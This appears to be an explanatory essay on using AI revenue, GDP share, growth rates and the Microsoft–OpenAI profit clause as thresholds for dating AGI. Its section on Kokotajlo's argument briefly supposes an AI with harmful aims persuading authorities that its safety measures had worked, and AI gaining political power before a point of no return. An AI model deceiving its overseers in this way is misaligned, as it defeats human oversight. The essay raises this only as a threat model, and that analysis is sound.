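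The highest proposed level is a majority of world GDP. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes extending the trend in AI revenue to that level as a simple way to date AGI. Half of the IMF's projection of world GDP for 2026 is about $63 trillion. In a similar calculation that they call very naive, You and Bye estimate that if AI revenue keeps tripling every year, it will equal the present size of the world economy in about six years.

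If AI companies were earning $63 trillion a year, the economic transformation would be obvious from almost any other statistic, so nobody would need revenue as a sign of it. The figure is useful as an end point for a trend, because forecasters can estimate when revenue would reach it and compare that date with dates from other methods. A lower threshold might give earlier warning, but someone would have to decide what it means.

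### Dating an automated coder

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project added a revenue method to its forecasting model. The method estimates when AI will reach a milestone narrower than AGI, which the project calls an Automated Coder. This is an AI so useful for programming that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code.

The method relies on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score for each model that Epoch AI combines from many benchmarks. AI Futures Project researchers fitted a curve that relates ECI to the annualized revenue of the leading AI developer. They report that revenue has risen tenfold for every 15 points so far, which gives this formula:

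revenue after a gain of n points = starting revenue × 10^(n ÷ 15)

A gain of 5 points multiplies revenue by 10^(1/3), or about 2.2, and a gain of 10 points multiplies it by 4.6. The researchers then guess the leading company's revenue when it first has an Automated Coder. They use the curve to convert that revenue into an ECI score, and the rest of the model to estimate when developers will reach that score. In August the project put the current score at 161 and assumed it was rising by 15 points a year.

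Using ECI as an intermediate step, instead of extrapolating directly from past revenue, lets the model adjust for changes in the pace of AI progress. It can forecast lower capability and therefore later revenue if companies build data centers more slowly, or earlier revenue if AI speeds up AI research.

Taken together, 15 points a year and tenfold growth per 15 points imply that revenue will grow tenfold every year. Anthropic's did so for several years, but the researchers expect growth to slow soon and use 5 to 7 times a year as their median for the current rate. The table shows how much this matters. It starts from Anthropic's $65 billion at the end of July 2026 and tries three possible revenue levels for an Automated Coder, chosen here only as illustrations:

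| Revenue growth per year | Reaches $300 billion | Reaches $1 trillion | Reaches $3 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | March 2027 | October 2027 | March 2028 |
| 7 times | May 2027 | December 2027 | July 2028 |
| 5 times | July 2027 | April 2028 | December 2028 |
| 2 times | October 2028 | July 2030 | February 2032 |

When revenue grows quickly, an error in the threshold has little effect on the forecast date. If revenue grows sevenfold each year, raising the threshold from $300 billion to $3 trillion delays the date by 14 months. If revenue only doubles each year, the same change delays it by more than three years. Being precise about what revenue means therefore matters more for people who expect slow growth.

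The tenfold figure depends on which company the researchers follow. It matches Anthropic's history, but OpenAI was larger until the spring of 2026. Revenue at whichever company was ahead rose from $2 billion at the end of 2023 to $65 billion at the end of July 2026, or slightly less than 4 times a year. If ECI rose by 15 points a year throughout, a tenfold increase in revenue corresponded to a rise of about 26 points. The project's median of 5 to 7 times a year falls between the two histories, which seems a sensible compromise, but it was too high for the months that followed. Anthropic's run rate grew from $65 billion to $81 billion between July and October, or about 2.4 times a year. Growth in October alone was equivalent to almost 5 times a year, so it is too early to say that the assumption has failed.

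The researchers acknowledge other weaknesses. A developer can increase its revenue by using more of its chips to serve customers and fewer to train models, or by raising its margins, and neither requires a more capable model. Even without such changes, revenue might not keep rising exponentially with ECI. It is also hard to check whether capability drives revenue at all, because if ECI rises by about the same amount every year, a curve based on ECI fits past revenue about as well as one based on the date. The two curves would give different forecasts only if capability progress sped up or slowed down.

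For these reasons the project gives more weight to coding uplift, which is how much faster programmers work with AI than without it. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, estimates that uplift is now 2x and expects an Automated Coder when it reaches about 20x. He thinks uplift minus one doubles every five months. Growing from 1 to 19 takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so counting from August 2026, uplift would reach 20x in May 2028.

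The project's third method uses the length of programming tasks that AI can complete. Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave basically the same answer, and took this as some reason for greater confidence. The agreement is weaker evidence because the methods aren't fully independent. The same people chose the parameters for all three, and they admit they may have been subconsciously biased towards confirming their existing views. The full model also uses the same forecasts of computing and research progress in each case. One of the model's three authors thought its output too confident and lowered its 70 percent chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 to 60 percent.

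### Why the same revenue gives different dates

In April 2025, Erdil also began with revenue growth, but his median date for the full automation of remote work was about 20 years away. If Nvidia's revenue kept growing exponentially, it would reach $20 trillion in seven or eight years, which he thought was too soon. Since early 2023, however, Nvidia's annualized revenue had been rising linearly, by about $20 billion every quarter. At that pace, reaching $20 trillion would take about 250 years, which he thought was far too pessimistic.

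He settled on a curve between the two, in which the growth rate falls by about 30 percent each time revenue doubles. With exponential growth it would not fall at all, and with a straight line it would fall by half. The effect is easiest to see if we start from the latest combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic and change nothing else. In every row below, revenue starts at $131 billion and is growing at a rate of 3 times a year, and the target is Erdil's $20 trillion:

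| Fall in growth rate with each doubling of revenue | Years to $20 trillion | Date reached |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.6 | 2031 |
| 10% | 6.9 | 2033 |
| 20% | 11 | 2038 |
| 30% | 22 | 2048 |
| 50% (same dollar increase every year) | 138 | 2160s |

The forecast date depends mostly on how much growth slows as revenue gets larger. Revenue has to double a little over seven times to reach $20 trillion, so even a modest slowdown compounds. The threshold matters much less. If growth doesn't slow, lowering it from $20 trillion to $2 trillion brings the date forward by only about two years.

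Erdil and the AI Futures Project give different dates partly because they are forecasting different events. An AI that replaces programmers at one company could arrive long before AI that replaces every remote worker. But they also disagree about what would happen in between. The AI Futures Project expects automated coding to speed up AI research, which would produce better models and more revenue. Erdil thinks AI research needs large experiments and real-world data as well as clever ideas, so a huge supply of artificial researchers would soon run short of both. He gave only about a 10 percent chance that, in the next decade, progress in AI algorithms would become ten times faster for several months without a large increase in computing power. He does expect AI to accelerate economic growth, but only after it has automated much of the economy.

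Erdil's main historical example is the internet. Revenue at internet companies doubled every year on average during the 1990s, from less than $1 billion to $800 billion, and then growth slowed by a factor of ten. After inflation, revenue has doubled at most twice more since 2000. Erdil also reached a date about 20 years away by a different calculation. If chips keep getting cheaper at the present rate, spending $10 trillion a year on computing in the mid-2040s would buy roughly ten times the processing power of all human brains. That estimate depends on a very uncertain figure for a brain's processing power rather than on a revenue curve.

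Nvidia's revenue hasn't slowed as Erdil expected. He put spending on its AI chips at about $100 billion in 2024. In the quarter to July 2026, its data-center revenue was $89 billion, or $356 billion a year, which implies growth of about 1.9 times a year. That is almost the exact rate needed to reach $20 trillion within seven or eight years of his writing. If annualized revenue had instead risen by a steady $20 billion each quarter, it would have reached only about $260 billion. Still, two years is a short test of a forecast about decades, and an internet analyst in 1998 could also have said that there was no sign of a slowdown.

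You and Bye suggest asking why revenue has grown. Some growth comes from progress, as better models do things that earlier ones couldn't, and some comes from diffusion, as more people start using existing AI. Diffusion slows after a few years because sellers run out of new customers. Progress can start it again, as it did with chatbots and coding agents, and AI that could manage large projects or do most office work might bring further bursts of sales. If each advance opens a new market, revenue can keep growing as long as advances continue, but it will flatten even while models improve if customers adopt frontier AI once and then mostly stop increasing their spending.

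A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *The tables have turned on AI sceptics*, argues that cautious people should put more weight on trends in benchmarks and revenue than on surveys of experts, who may not have thought much about how AI would affect economic growth. One commenter objected that the same reasoning, applied to Tesla in its fastest years, would have implied that the company would take over the world economy. Nobody believed that, because people knew what would stop it. The commenter argued that one has to say what AI will do before saying whether its revenue will keep growing, and that a revenue chart doesn't help with that.

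The objection is right about the chart, but it applies equally to forecasts of a slowdown. Erdil's 30 percent is also a judgement about which past industries AI will resemble, and he says the exact number isn't essential to his case. People who use the same model can still disagree in this way. A reader of *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the AI Futures Project's post about its revenue method, pointed out that Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland were no closer than before in their dates for AI that matches top human experts at nearly everything. Lifland expects later dates partly because he thinks the model may contain undiscovered mistakes, and partly because developers may run short of good training data.

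## Would AI's share of GDP be a better threshold?

A threshold such as $1 trillion a year gets a little easier to reach every year, because prices rise and the economy grows. A share of GDP doesn't have this problem. But people use "AI's share of GDP" to mean several different quantities, and most of them can stay small while AI greatly changes the economy. Other proposed thresholds use the growth rate of GDP, which is harder to misread but may rise too late to serve as a warning.

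### What the share can mean

The simplest version divides AI developers' revenue by GDP. The latest combined run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic, $131 billion, is 0.10 percent of the IMF's projection of world output for 2026. This leaves out other developers, such as Google, and the many companies that build products on developers' models. Exponential View, a technology newsletter and research group, tried to count them all. Its estimate, which You and Bye cite, is that the generative AI industry had annualized revenue of about $175 billion in June 2026, or 0.14 percent of world output.

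Exponential View could not simply add up the companies' sales, because AI companies are often each other's customers. *The Shape of The AI Economy*, a summary of its report, gives the example of someone who pays $100 for Cursor, a programming tool. About $60 goes to a developer such as Anthropic for the use of its models, and the developer pays about $30 of that to a cloud company for computing:

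| Company | Revenue | Paid to the next company | Value added |
|---|---|---|---|
| App maker | $100 | $60 | $40 |
| AI developer | $60 | $30 | $30 |
| Cloud company | $30 | – | $30 |
| Total | $190 | | $100 |

The customer spent only $100, which matches the total value added (the example leaves out electricity and other supplies).

Chip sales complicate the sum further. DeLong reports in *Exponential View Has an Informed View of the Money Flows* that the industry took in $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, of which data-center operators kept $22.5 billion, AI developers $5 billion and app makers $2.5 billion. In the same quarter, Nvidia sold $81.6 billion of chips and other chip designers sold $15 billion. Adding these sales to the $30 billion would more than quadruple the total. GDP includes both, because national statisticians count a chip as an investment when a cloud company buys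 it, and later also count the computing it helps to produce. But chip sales reflect what cloud companies expect customers to want in future, so including them makes the share a poorer measure of present demand.

Even the $175 billion includes some money from investors rather than customers. Azeem Azhar, Exponential View's founder, explained in a podcast interview, *Full Transcript*, that the estimate counts what AI developers spend on training models in other companies' data centers, which investors partly fund. The estimate also excludes China and relies on financial models of about a thousand companies, many of which publish little. Azhar put revenue over the previous twelve months at $110 billion, which is 0.34 percent of US GDP. The annualized figure of $175 billion is 0.54 percent. *The Shape of The AI Economy* gives 0.42 percent without saying which period it used. All three percentages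 divide sales from many countries by the GDP of the US alone.

*Measuring the AI Economy* (Korinek and McKelvey, 2026) estimates something closer to value added. It treats all the AI data centers and research labs in the United States as if they were on an island. The island's GDP is what it produces minus what it imports from the human economy, including electricity and engineers' work. For 2025, the paper counts $164 billion of AI services and $110 billion of training, which it treats as investment in future models, and subtracts $23 billion for power and staff. This leaves an "AI GDP" of about $250 billion, or 0.8 percent of US GDP. Ordinary value added would include the wages, but the paper subtracts them to separate what machines contribute from what people do.

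Korinek and McKelvey's figure of $164 billion is much more than the revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which together came to about $17 billion in 2025. The gap arises because they start from the electricity that AI data centers use, work out how many hours the chips ran, and value those hours at rental prices. They assume that half the computing served users, and add 50 percent for the companies' margins. Answers from free chatbots therefore count as output, and so, presumably, does AI that a company runs for its own purposes. This is a sensible way to measure production, but the result depends heavily on the assumed split between training and use, for which there is little data.

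| Meaning of AI's share | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue, latest run rate | $131 billion | 0.10% of world output |
| Generative AI revenue without double counting, June 2026 annualized | $175 billion | 0.14% of world output |
| Cloud companies' investment above its trend before AI, 2026 | $535 billion | 0.42% of world output |
| "AI GDP" of the United States, 2025 | $250 billion | 0.8% of US GDP |

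The investment figure comes from *The Shape of The AI Economy*, which projects that these companies will invest about $848 billion in total in 2026. Investment can rise long before AI does much useful work, or fall after companies have built what they need.

In the broadest sense, AI's share of GDP is the share of output that people produce with AI's help. This can be much larger than the AI sector's sales. Americans spend less than 2 percent of GDP on electricity, for example, but hardly any business could operate without it. A question about this share would be the most interesting and the hardest to resolve. If a lawyer drafts a contract with help from Claude, the whole fee counts as the law firm's output, and nobody records how much of the work depended on the model.

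### When revenue would reach 1 percent and 10 percent

Exponential View's estimate is the best starting point for a projection because it covers most of the industry and removes double counting. If AI revenue multiplies by g each year and world output grows by 5 percent a year in dollars, then:

years to reach the target = ln(target share ÷ 0.14%) ÷ ln(g ÷ 1.05)

| Revenue growth per year | Reaches 1% of world output | Reaches 10% of world output |
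|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 3.1 years (summer 2029) | 6.6 years (early 2033) |
| 3 times | 1.9 years (spring 2028) | 4.1 years (summer 2030) |

The starting figure has only a modest effect on the dates. If the true figure for June 2026 were twice as high, perhaps because of sales in China, the dates would be about eight months earlier with tripling revenue and 13 months earlier with doubling revenue.

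A 1 percent share would not be remarkable for a successful industry. A 10 percent share would mean sales of $15 trillion to $18 trillion a year, and AI companies probably could not earn that much without doing a large part of the world's work. A high share would therefore be good evidence of transformation, but a low share is much harder to interpret because AI companies' revenue depends on what they charge.

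### Why the share can fall as AI spreads

Suppose that customers' demand for AI work follows the formula Q = A × P^(−e). Q is the amount they buy, P is its price, and A is a constant that reflects how useful the work is to them. The exponent e is the price elasticity of demand. If the price falls by 1 percent, customers buy about e percent more. Revenue is price times quantity:

R = P × Q = A × P^(1 − e)

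If the price falls by a factor of k, so that P becomes P ÷ k, revenue becomes:

A × (P ÷ k)^(1 − e) = R × k^(e − 1)

Everything depends on whether e is above or below 1:

| Elasticity (e) | Amount bought after a tenfold price cut | Revenue after a tenfold price cut | Revenue after a thousandfold price cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.2 times as much | 0.32 times | 0.03 times |
| 1 | 10 times | unchanged | unchanged |
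| 1.1 | 13 times | 1.3 times | 2 times |
| 1.5 | 32 times | 3.2 times | 32 times |
| 1.8 | 63 times | 6.3 times | 250 times |

With an elasticity of 0.5, customers use more than three times as much AI after a tenfold price cut but spend about a third as much on it. Anyone who judged AI's importance by its share of GDP would conclude that it was becoming less important.

A sector's share of the economy can shrink while its output grows, as happened with farming. In 1900 about 40 percent of American workers were on farms. Farms produce far more now, but farming accounts for only about 1 percent of US GDP because people don't eat much more when food gets cheaper. Computers are a closer comparison to AI. The share of the US economy spent on computer hardware, which Hanson bet on in 2014, fell by about a third between 1997 and 2012, while computers became far more powerful and people began to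 carry them in their pockets. Korinek and McKelvey describe the same pattern for computer chips, whose share of GDP stayed modest and fairly stable for decades because each generation was so much cheaper for the same performance.

*The Shape of The AI Economy* gives electric light as a more extreme case. It says that light became 99.97 percent cheaper between 1880 and 1920 and had almost no direct effect on GDP. The numbers look doubtful, since the paper also says that an hour's wage came to buy 40,000 times more light, and both can be true only if hourly pay rose about twelvefold. But cheap light clearly changed people's lives more than spending on it would suggest.

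Estimates of the elasticity for AI are mostly above 1, but they vary enough to make a large difference to revenue. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) puts it "just above one" in the short run, while *The Shape of The AI Economy* reports 1.2 to 1.8. The second paper also reports that the number of tokens (pieces of text) Google's models processed each month rose from 9.7 trillion to 480 trillion while prices fell by 97 percent. If lower prices caused all of that growth, the elasticity was about 1.1. A later article by Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis, also titled *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, finds that the price of a given level of AI performance has fallen roughly a thousandfold. By the formula, a fall that large would double revenue at an elasticity of 1.1 and multiply it by 250 at 1.8.

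The combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic has grown about sixtyfold since the start of 2024. This growth doesn't show which elasticity is right, because A has changed too. Newer models can do work that customers could not have bought from AI at any price in 2023, and many customers pay for the newest models, whose prices have fallen much less. The formula isolates the effect of price, so a forecaster also has to guess how quickly AI will become useful for new things.

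Korinek and McKelvey's figures show how far spending and output can diverge. In current dollars, US AI GDP grew from $42 billion in 2023 to $250 billion in 2025. Valued at 2023 prices and adjusted for quality, it grew to $31 trillion, about the size of the whole US economy. Nobody thinks AI doubled American living standards in two years. The adjustment relies on benchmark scores, and a model that gives many more good answers to test questions may be only slightly more useful to a business. Still, AI's share of GDP could be almost anything between 1 and 100 percent, depending on which year's prices one uses.

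The pattern could reverse if AI becomes good enough to replace workers in general. Korinek and McKelvey suggest that sellers would then set prices based on human wages instead of the prices of last year's models, so prices might fall more slowly or even rise. AI's share of GDP could then climb steeply, depending on the price of AI work relative to wages. That relative price is unknown, which is also why it is so hard to derive a revenue threshold from wages.

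### Thresholds on growth

Growth in GDP avoids part of the pricing problem. When AI makes a product cheaper, customers can spend what they save on something else, and real GDP, which adjusts for price changes, counts the extra production whichever company sells it. Several people have therefore defined transformative AI, or the speed of its arrival, by growth in world output. Daniel Kokotajlo quotes two such definitions in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020). Ajeya Cotra defines transformative AI as software that would make the world economy grow ten times faster if people used it everywhere it was profitable. Paul Christiano calls a "takeoff", the period in which AI transforms the world, slow if world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in a single year. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, has proposed a simpler benchmark, growth of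 10 percent a year.

| Threshold | Growth per year | Time for output to double |
|---|---|---|
| Recent world growth | about 3% | 23 years |
| Nadella's benchmark | 10% | 7.3 years |
| Christiano's four-year doubling | 19% | 4 years |
| Cotra's tenfold acceleration | about 30% | 2.6 years |
| Christiano's one-year doubling | 100% | 1 year |

Cotra's definition is the hardest to turn into a forecasting question. It concerns what would happen if businesses used AI wherever it was profitable. They might not do so, so statistics on actual growth can't show whether a system meets the definition.

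AI companies' revenue would have to be far larger than it is now for its growth alone to meet even Nadella's benchmark. AI revenue is 0.14 percent of world output, so tripling it in a year would add 0.28 percent to output. For tripling to add 10 percent, the share would first have to reach 5 percent, which would take until late 2029 if revenue tripled every year from June 2026. The date would be later if customers cut other spending to pay for AI. But AI could raise growth sooner by making its users more productive.

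Growth questions can also resolve yes for reasons unrelated to AI. US output grew at an annual rate of over 30 percent in the third quarter of 2020, as businesses reopened after the first pandemic lockdowns. Ireland's GDP grew by about a quarter in 2015, mainly because multinational companies moved assets there for tax purposes. A question writer can avoid most of these cases by using a large economy and an average over several years, but the average is slow to reflect a real acceleration. If growth jumped from 2.5 percent to 10 percent, the five-year average would rise only to 4 percent in the first year.

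People have bet on economic growth as well as on AI revenue. MacAskill and his allies bet on a surge in US GDP per person, at odds where they break even if the chance of a surge is 20 percent.

### What economists expect

Most economists think a surge in growth is unlikely, even if AI becomes extremely capable. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed economists, AI experts, the general public and "superforecasters" (people with unusually accurate forecasting records) between October 2025 and February 2026. Respondents forecast US growth, both overall and under three scenarios for AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI outperforms people at most mental and physical tasks while being as cheap and reliable as a human worker.

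| Group | Overall forecast for 2045–2049 | Forecast in the rapid scenario | 80% range in the rapid scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 1.0–7.0% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 1.0–7.0% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 5.3% | 2.3–9.3% |
| General public | 2.8% | 4.5% | 2.5–7.1% |

These are medians for average annual growth over the five years. The top of every group's range is below 10 percent, so in these respondents' view, AI that meets most definitions of AGI could easily fall short of Nadella's benchmark. On average, economists gave the rapid scenario a 14 percent chance.

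An extra percentage point of growth is still a lot of money. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a shorter account of the same survey, growth of 3.5 percent a year would make the US economy 25 percent larger in 2050 than growth of 2.5 percent would. The country last had a decade of growth above 3.5 percent between 1992 and 2001.

The economists gave several reasons for expecting no more than this. Electricity, cars and personal computers were in wide use for decades before productivity rose. They also expected people to remain a bottleneck in some industries, power plants and data centers to take years to build, and an aging population to hold back growth. Some noted that no developed economy has sustained double-digit growth. Most respondents with the highest forecasts expected AI to produce scientific breakthroughs that would outweigh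 these obstacles.

The comparison with electricity and computers is weaker than it seems for the rapid scenario, because those inventions needed people to operate them. An AI that can do most jobs at least as cheaply as a person could supply the labor that usually limits growth. Karger and colleagues cite Erdil and Besiroglu, who estimate a roughly 50% chance of explosive growth by 2100 if AI can broadly replace human workers. By contrast, the economist Daron Acemoglu expects AI to add only about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth in the near term.

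The survey is a limited guide to what economists think. Karger and colleagues invited 4,866 experts, and about 3 percent completed the survey, which took eight hours on average. The economists who completed it were younger and less often cited than those invited, and the final sample of 69 included only two from the group of especially well-known economists. Weighting the answers to correct for differences in experience and location had little effect on the results.

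Karger and colleagues also found that the experts disagreed about long-run growth mainly because they had different views of how highly capable AI would affect the economy, and much less because they expected different rates of AI progress. This makes it harder to use growth as a sign of AI capability. If growth stayed at 3 percent, an economist who expects slow adoption could say that AI was already very capable, a sceptic could say that it wasn't, and the growth figures would not help to decide who was right.

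### Kokotajlo's argument against GDP

Kokotajlo objects to growth thresholds for a different reason, which is that growth may come too late. He cares about timelines because he wants to prevent a catastrophe. For that purpose the important date is the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. His argument runs as follows:

1. World output will speed up only after AI has certain abilities and businesses have had time to use them.
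2. A point of no return would also follow from certain abilities, after a delay of its own.
3. The two sets of abilities may differ, and so may the two delays.
4. Growth is therefore a reliable guide to the point of no return only if someone can show that both the abilities and the delays are closely matched.

Kokotajlo makes the third step plausible with several scenarios. Speeding up the whole economy could take years, because it means designing new products, building factories and overcoming established companies. Gaining political power might need much less. One very clever AI that cost $1 million a day to run would be far too expensive to replace ordinary workers, but it could be worth the money as an adviser to a political faction. An AI with harmful aims might only have to persuade the authorities that the safety measures applied to it had worked, when many respected people already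 believed they had. Rival governments might also keep their best systems secret, so nobody could buy them.

He cites the European empires as a precedent. By 1700 European powers ruled much of the Americas and dominated the oceans, and he thinks it was already clear whose culture and institutions would spread around the world. But growth in world output did not pick up much until about 1850, so someone watching for faster growth would have missed the conquests that mattered most. He adds that predicting AI by extending the trend in world output is like predicting fossil fuel use from the trend in global temperature, because both treat an effect as the cause.

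A reader commenting on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* argued that the acceleration started earlier than Kokotajlo claimed, since the growth rate of the world's population had already doubled to 0.18 percent a year by 1700 and reached 0.41 percent by 1820. Kokotajlo agreed that output in the most advanced countries would be a better measure than world output, because growth would probably speed up there first, but he thought most of his argument still held. This seems right, since his main point doesn't depend on the 18th century. An acceleration that historians can barely detect would have given people at the time little warning.

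In a later review of his own post, Kokotajlo reports that Christiano was also unconvinced and still expected growth to speed up before any point of no return. Christiano argued that companies will develop AI products much faster than past products, so they will have months or years to sell each generation and raise growth before a much better one exists. This is the strongest reply because it challenges the assumption of a long delay, but it works only if businesses and governments allow such fast adoption. *Extreme GDP growth is a bad operating definition of "slow takeoff"* describes the view, common among people who expect a sudden takeoff, that governments will stop AI from changing industries such as housing and medicine. Very capable AI could then exist for some time without making most people richer.

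Kokotajlo's argument is weaker against revenue. In one of his scenarios, growth speeds up too late to serve as a warning, but people are already alarmed because weaker AI systems have become "incredibly profitable". Revenue would have given an earlier warning than growth, because customers can start paying for AI years before it shows up in world output. Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project now uses revenue in its forecasts. But in another of his scenarios, a government takes over a country's main computing centers and builds an AGI that costs $10,000 per hour of thought. Few customers could afford it, so AI revenue might hardly change before the point of no return.

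## Can AGI be defined by the profit it makes?

In 2023 Microsoft and OpenAI agreed that OpenAI's technology would count as "sufficient AGI" once it could earn the company's early investors a total of about $100 billion. OpenAI did not have to earn the money before claiming to have reached that point. Many people have since misstated the companies' definition of AGI as $100 billion of profit actually earned in a year. The test seems to have ended in April 2026, when the companies rewrote their agreement.

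### How the clause changed

In 2019 OpenAI needed money for computing but did not want to become a product company. It chose to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft, according to an announcement quoted in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026). Microsoft invested $1 billion that July. Microsoft's rights would not extend to AGI, and OpenAI's board would decide when AGI had arrived.

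The contract took its definition of AGI almost word for word from OpenAI's charter. Outsiders could confirm this only in 2026, when the contract became an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft, according to *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026). Musk accused OpenAI's leaders of breaking a commitment to keep it a nonprofit. The jury ruled against him in May, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026).

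OpenAI insisted on the AGI provision, according to The Daily Star's *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract*. The Information, a technology news site, reported that Microsoft's executives had few reservations about it in 2019 because people in the industry thought of AGI as a fantasy. However, Landymore's *Nonsensical Benchmark Hacking* summarises a Wall Street Journal article in which sources said that some of these executives considered the clause "arbitrary and unenforceable", but that Microsoft was too far behind in AI to refuse the deal.

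The clause mattered much more once ChatGPT made OpenAI's models valuable. Microsoft invested another $10 billion in January 2023, and the renegotiated contract included the new term "sufficient AGI". The profit figure became public in December 2024, when The Information described documents OpenAI had given investors. By 2025 OpenAI wanted to restructure its for-profit arm and needed Microsoft's approval. Microsoft withheld approval because it wanted the AGI clause removed, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft is reportedly barred from building its own AGI until 2030*.

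The two companies reached a compromise in October 2025 that required an independent panel of experts to verify any declaration of AGI. OpenAI (2025) announced that Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products until 2032, including models built after AGI. If the panel confirmed AGI, Microsoft would still lose its exclusive rights, its share of OpenAI's revenue and its access to OpenAI's confidential research methods, though that access would end in 2030 anyway.

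| Terms agreed in | Who decides that AGI has arrived | What a finding of AGI does |
|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | OpenAI's board | puts the new technology outside Microsoft's licence |
| January 2023 | OpenAI's board; for "sufficient AGI", OpenAI with Microsoft's agreement | ends Microsoft's exclusive rights and lets OpenAI sell through other cloud companies |
| October 2025 | OpenAI, then a panel of experts | ends exclusive rights, the revenue share and access to research methods |
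| April 2026 | nobody, as far as the announced terms go | has no effect on payments |

The second row is less certain than the others because it relies on leaks that don't fully agree. One source told The Information in 2024 that Microsoft would get everything OpenAI developed before 2030, whether or not it was AGI. In its later article, the outlet wrote that OpenAI's board could cut off Microsoft's access by declaring AGI.

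OpenAI's October 2025 announcement gave no definition of AGI for the panel to apply. On 27 February 2026 the companies said jointly that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for deciding whether OpenAI had achieved it had not changed. The profit test may therefore still have been in force that winter, although neither company mentioned a sum.

Two months later, OpenAI and Microsoft removed their reason for having a definition. Under the terms that OpenAI (2026) announced on 27 April, OpenAI pays Microsoft a share of its revenue until 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" and up to a fixed total. Microsoft's licence lasts until 2032 but is no longer exclusive. Quartz explains that Microsoft no longer has to assess whether OpenAI has achieved AGI to know what it is due, and Willison concludes that the clause no longer applies. He is probably right about everything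 that matters commercially, but the announcement doesn't mention research methods, so part of the old clause may still apply to them.

The revenue share had given OpenAI a strong reason to declare AGI early. According to Quartz, a source told CNBC that the rate was 20 percent. OpenAI's revenue was running at about $25 billion a year in the spring of 2026. If the rate applied to all of that revenue, a finding of AGI under the October terms would have saved OpenAI about $5 billion a year. At November's revenue, the saving would have been $10 billion a year.

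### Where the $100 billion came from

The sum came from the unusual terms on which OpenAI raised money. Its for-profit arm promised each investor a return up to a cap, and anything beyond the caps would eventually go to the nonprofit that controlled it. A January 2026 court ruling, FindLaw's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, gives Microsoft's caps:

| Year | Microsoft invested | Most it could receive | Multiple |
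|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $1 billion | $20 billion | 20 |
| 2021 | $2 billion | $12 billion | 6 |
| 2023 | $10 billion | $60 billion at first | 6 |
| Total | $13 billion | $92 billion | 7 |

Microsoft targeted the same total in its planning documents from early 2023, according to Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026). The Deep View, summarising The Information, puts Microsoft's share at $93 billion out of about $100 billion for all the initial investors.

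The threshold therefore depended on how much money OpenAI had raised and how hard its investors had bargained. If Microsoft had invested $5 billion in 2023 instead of $10 billion, on the same terms, the threshold for "sufficient AGI" would have been about $70 billion for the same technology.

The threshold may also have been rising, so a system that qualified as AGI in December could have failed to qualify the following January. Microsoft's $60 billion cap was due to grow by 20 percent a year from January 2025. If the definition followed the caps, as The Information's phrase "maximum total profits" suggests, Microsoft's part of the threshold alone would have reached about $118 billion in 2026 and $211 billion in 2030.

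### Earning the money and being able to earn it

The belief that the figure was annual seems to have started as a guess. Thurrott's *Microsoft, OpenAI Tied AGI Metric to Profits, Not Intelligence* assumed that the $100 billion meant yearly profits, while admitting that its author could not open the original article. It predicted that the partnership would last more or less forever, since OpenAI had never made a profit. A company that made $8 billion a year would reach $100 billion in total profits after twelve and a half years, but very few companies have ever made $100 billion in one year.

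The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* assumed that OpenAI had to earn the money first, though it did not call the figure annual. OpenAI did not expect an annual profit until 2029, so the article said the threshold could be many years away. But The Information had described systems with the "ability" to generate the profits. According to WIRED, OpenAI only had to show that its systems could earn the sum, and Microsoft had to agree.

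This trigger, unlike most in contracts, depended on a forecast, and the reports on the clause give no deadline for the profits. Without a deadline, any product that reliably makes $1 billion a year can reach $100 billion in a century.

OpenAI could have pointed to its valuation as evidence. In October 2025 Microsoft's stake of about 27 percent was worth roughly $135 billion, which values the whole company at $500 billion. Investors who pay that price expect future profits worth at least as much, which is five times the threshold. Microsoft, which was reportedly sceptical that AGI was near, could reasonably have replied that much of that value came from models OpenAI had not built yet, while The Information's wording covers systems that OpenAI "has developed".

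This reply raises the question of what counts as one system. OpenAI replaces its best models every few months, and none of them earned close to $100 billion before its successor arrived. Hardly any software would pass if OpenAI had to show that a particular model could earn the whole sum. But if it could count a series of successively better models, it might have passed in 2025 without having anything most people would call AGI.

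### Cases where profit and AGI come apart

The profit definition fails more badly if a system could meet it without meeting the charter's older definition, and accounts differ on whether one could. The Decoder describes profit as an addition to the charter's definition, so a system would have to outperform people at most valuable work and also make the money. A product that was merely lucrative could not qualify. Landymore describes "sufficient AGI" as something that OpenAI could declare separately, which would allow such a product to qualify.

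| Case | AGI by the charter? | Has earned $100 billion? | Could earn $100 billion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's ordinary software and cloud business | no | yes | yes |
| AGI that several competitors sell at cost | yes | no | only without the competitors |
| AGI that its developer gives away | yes | no | yes, if the developer charged for it |
| AGI that a government keeps secret | yes | no | yes, if the government sold it |

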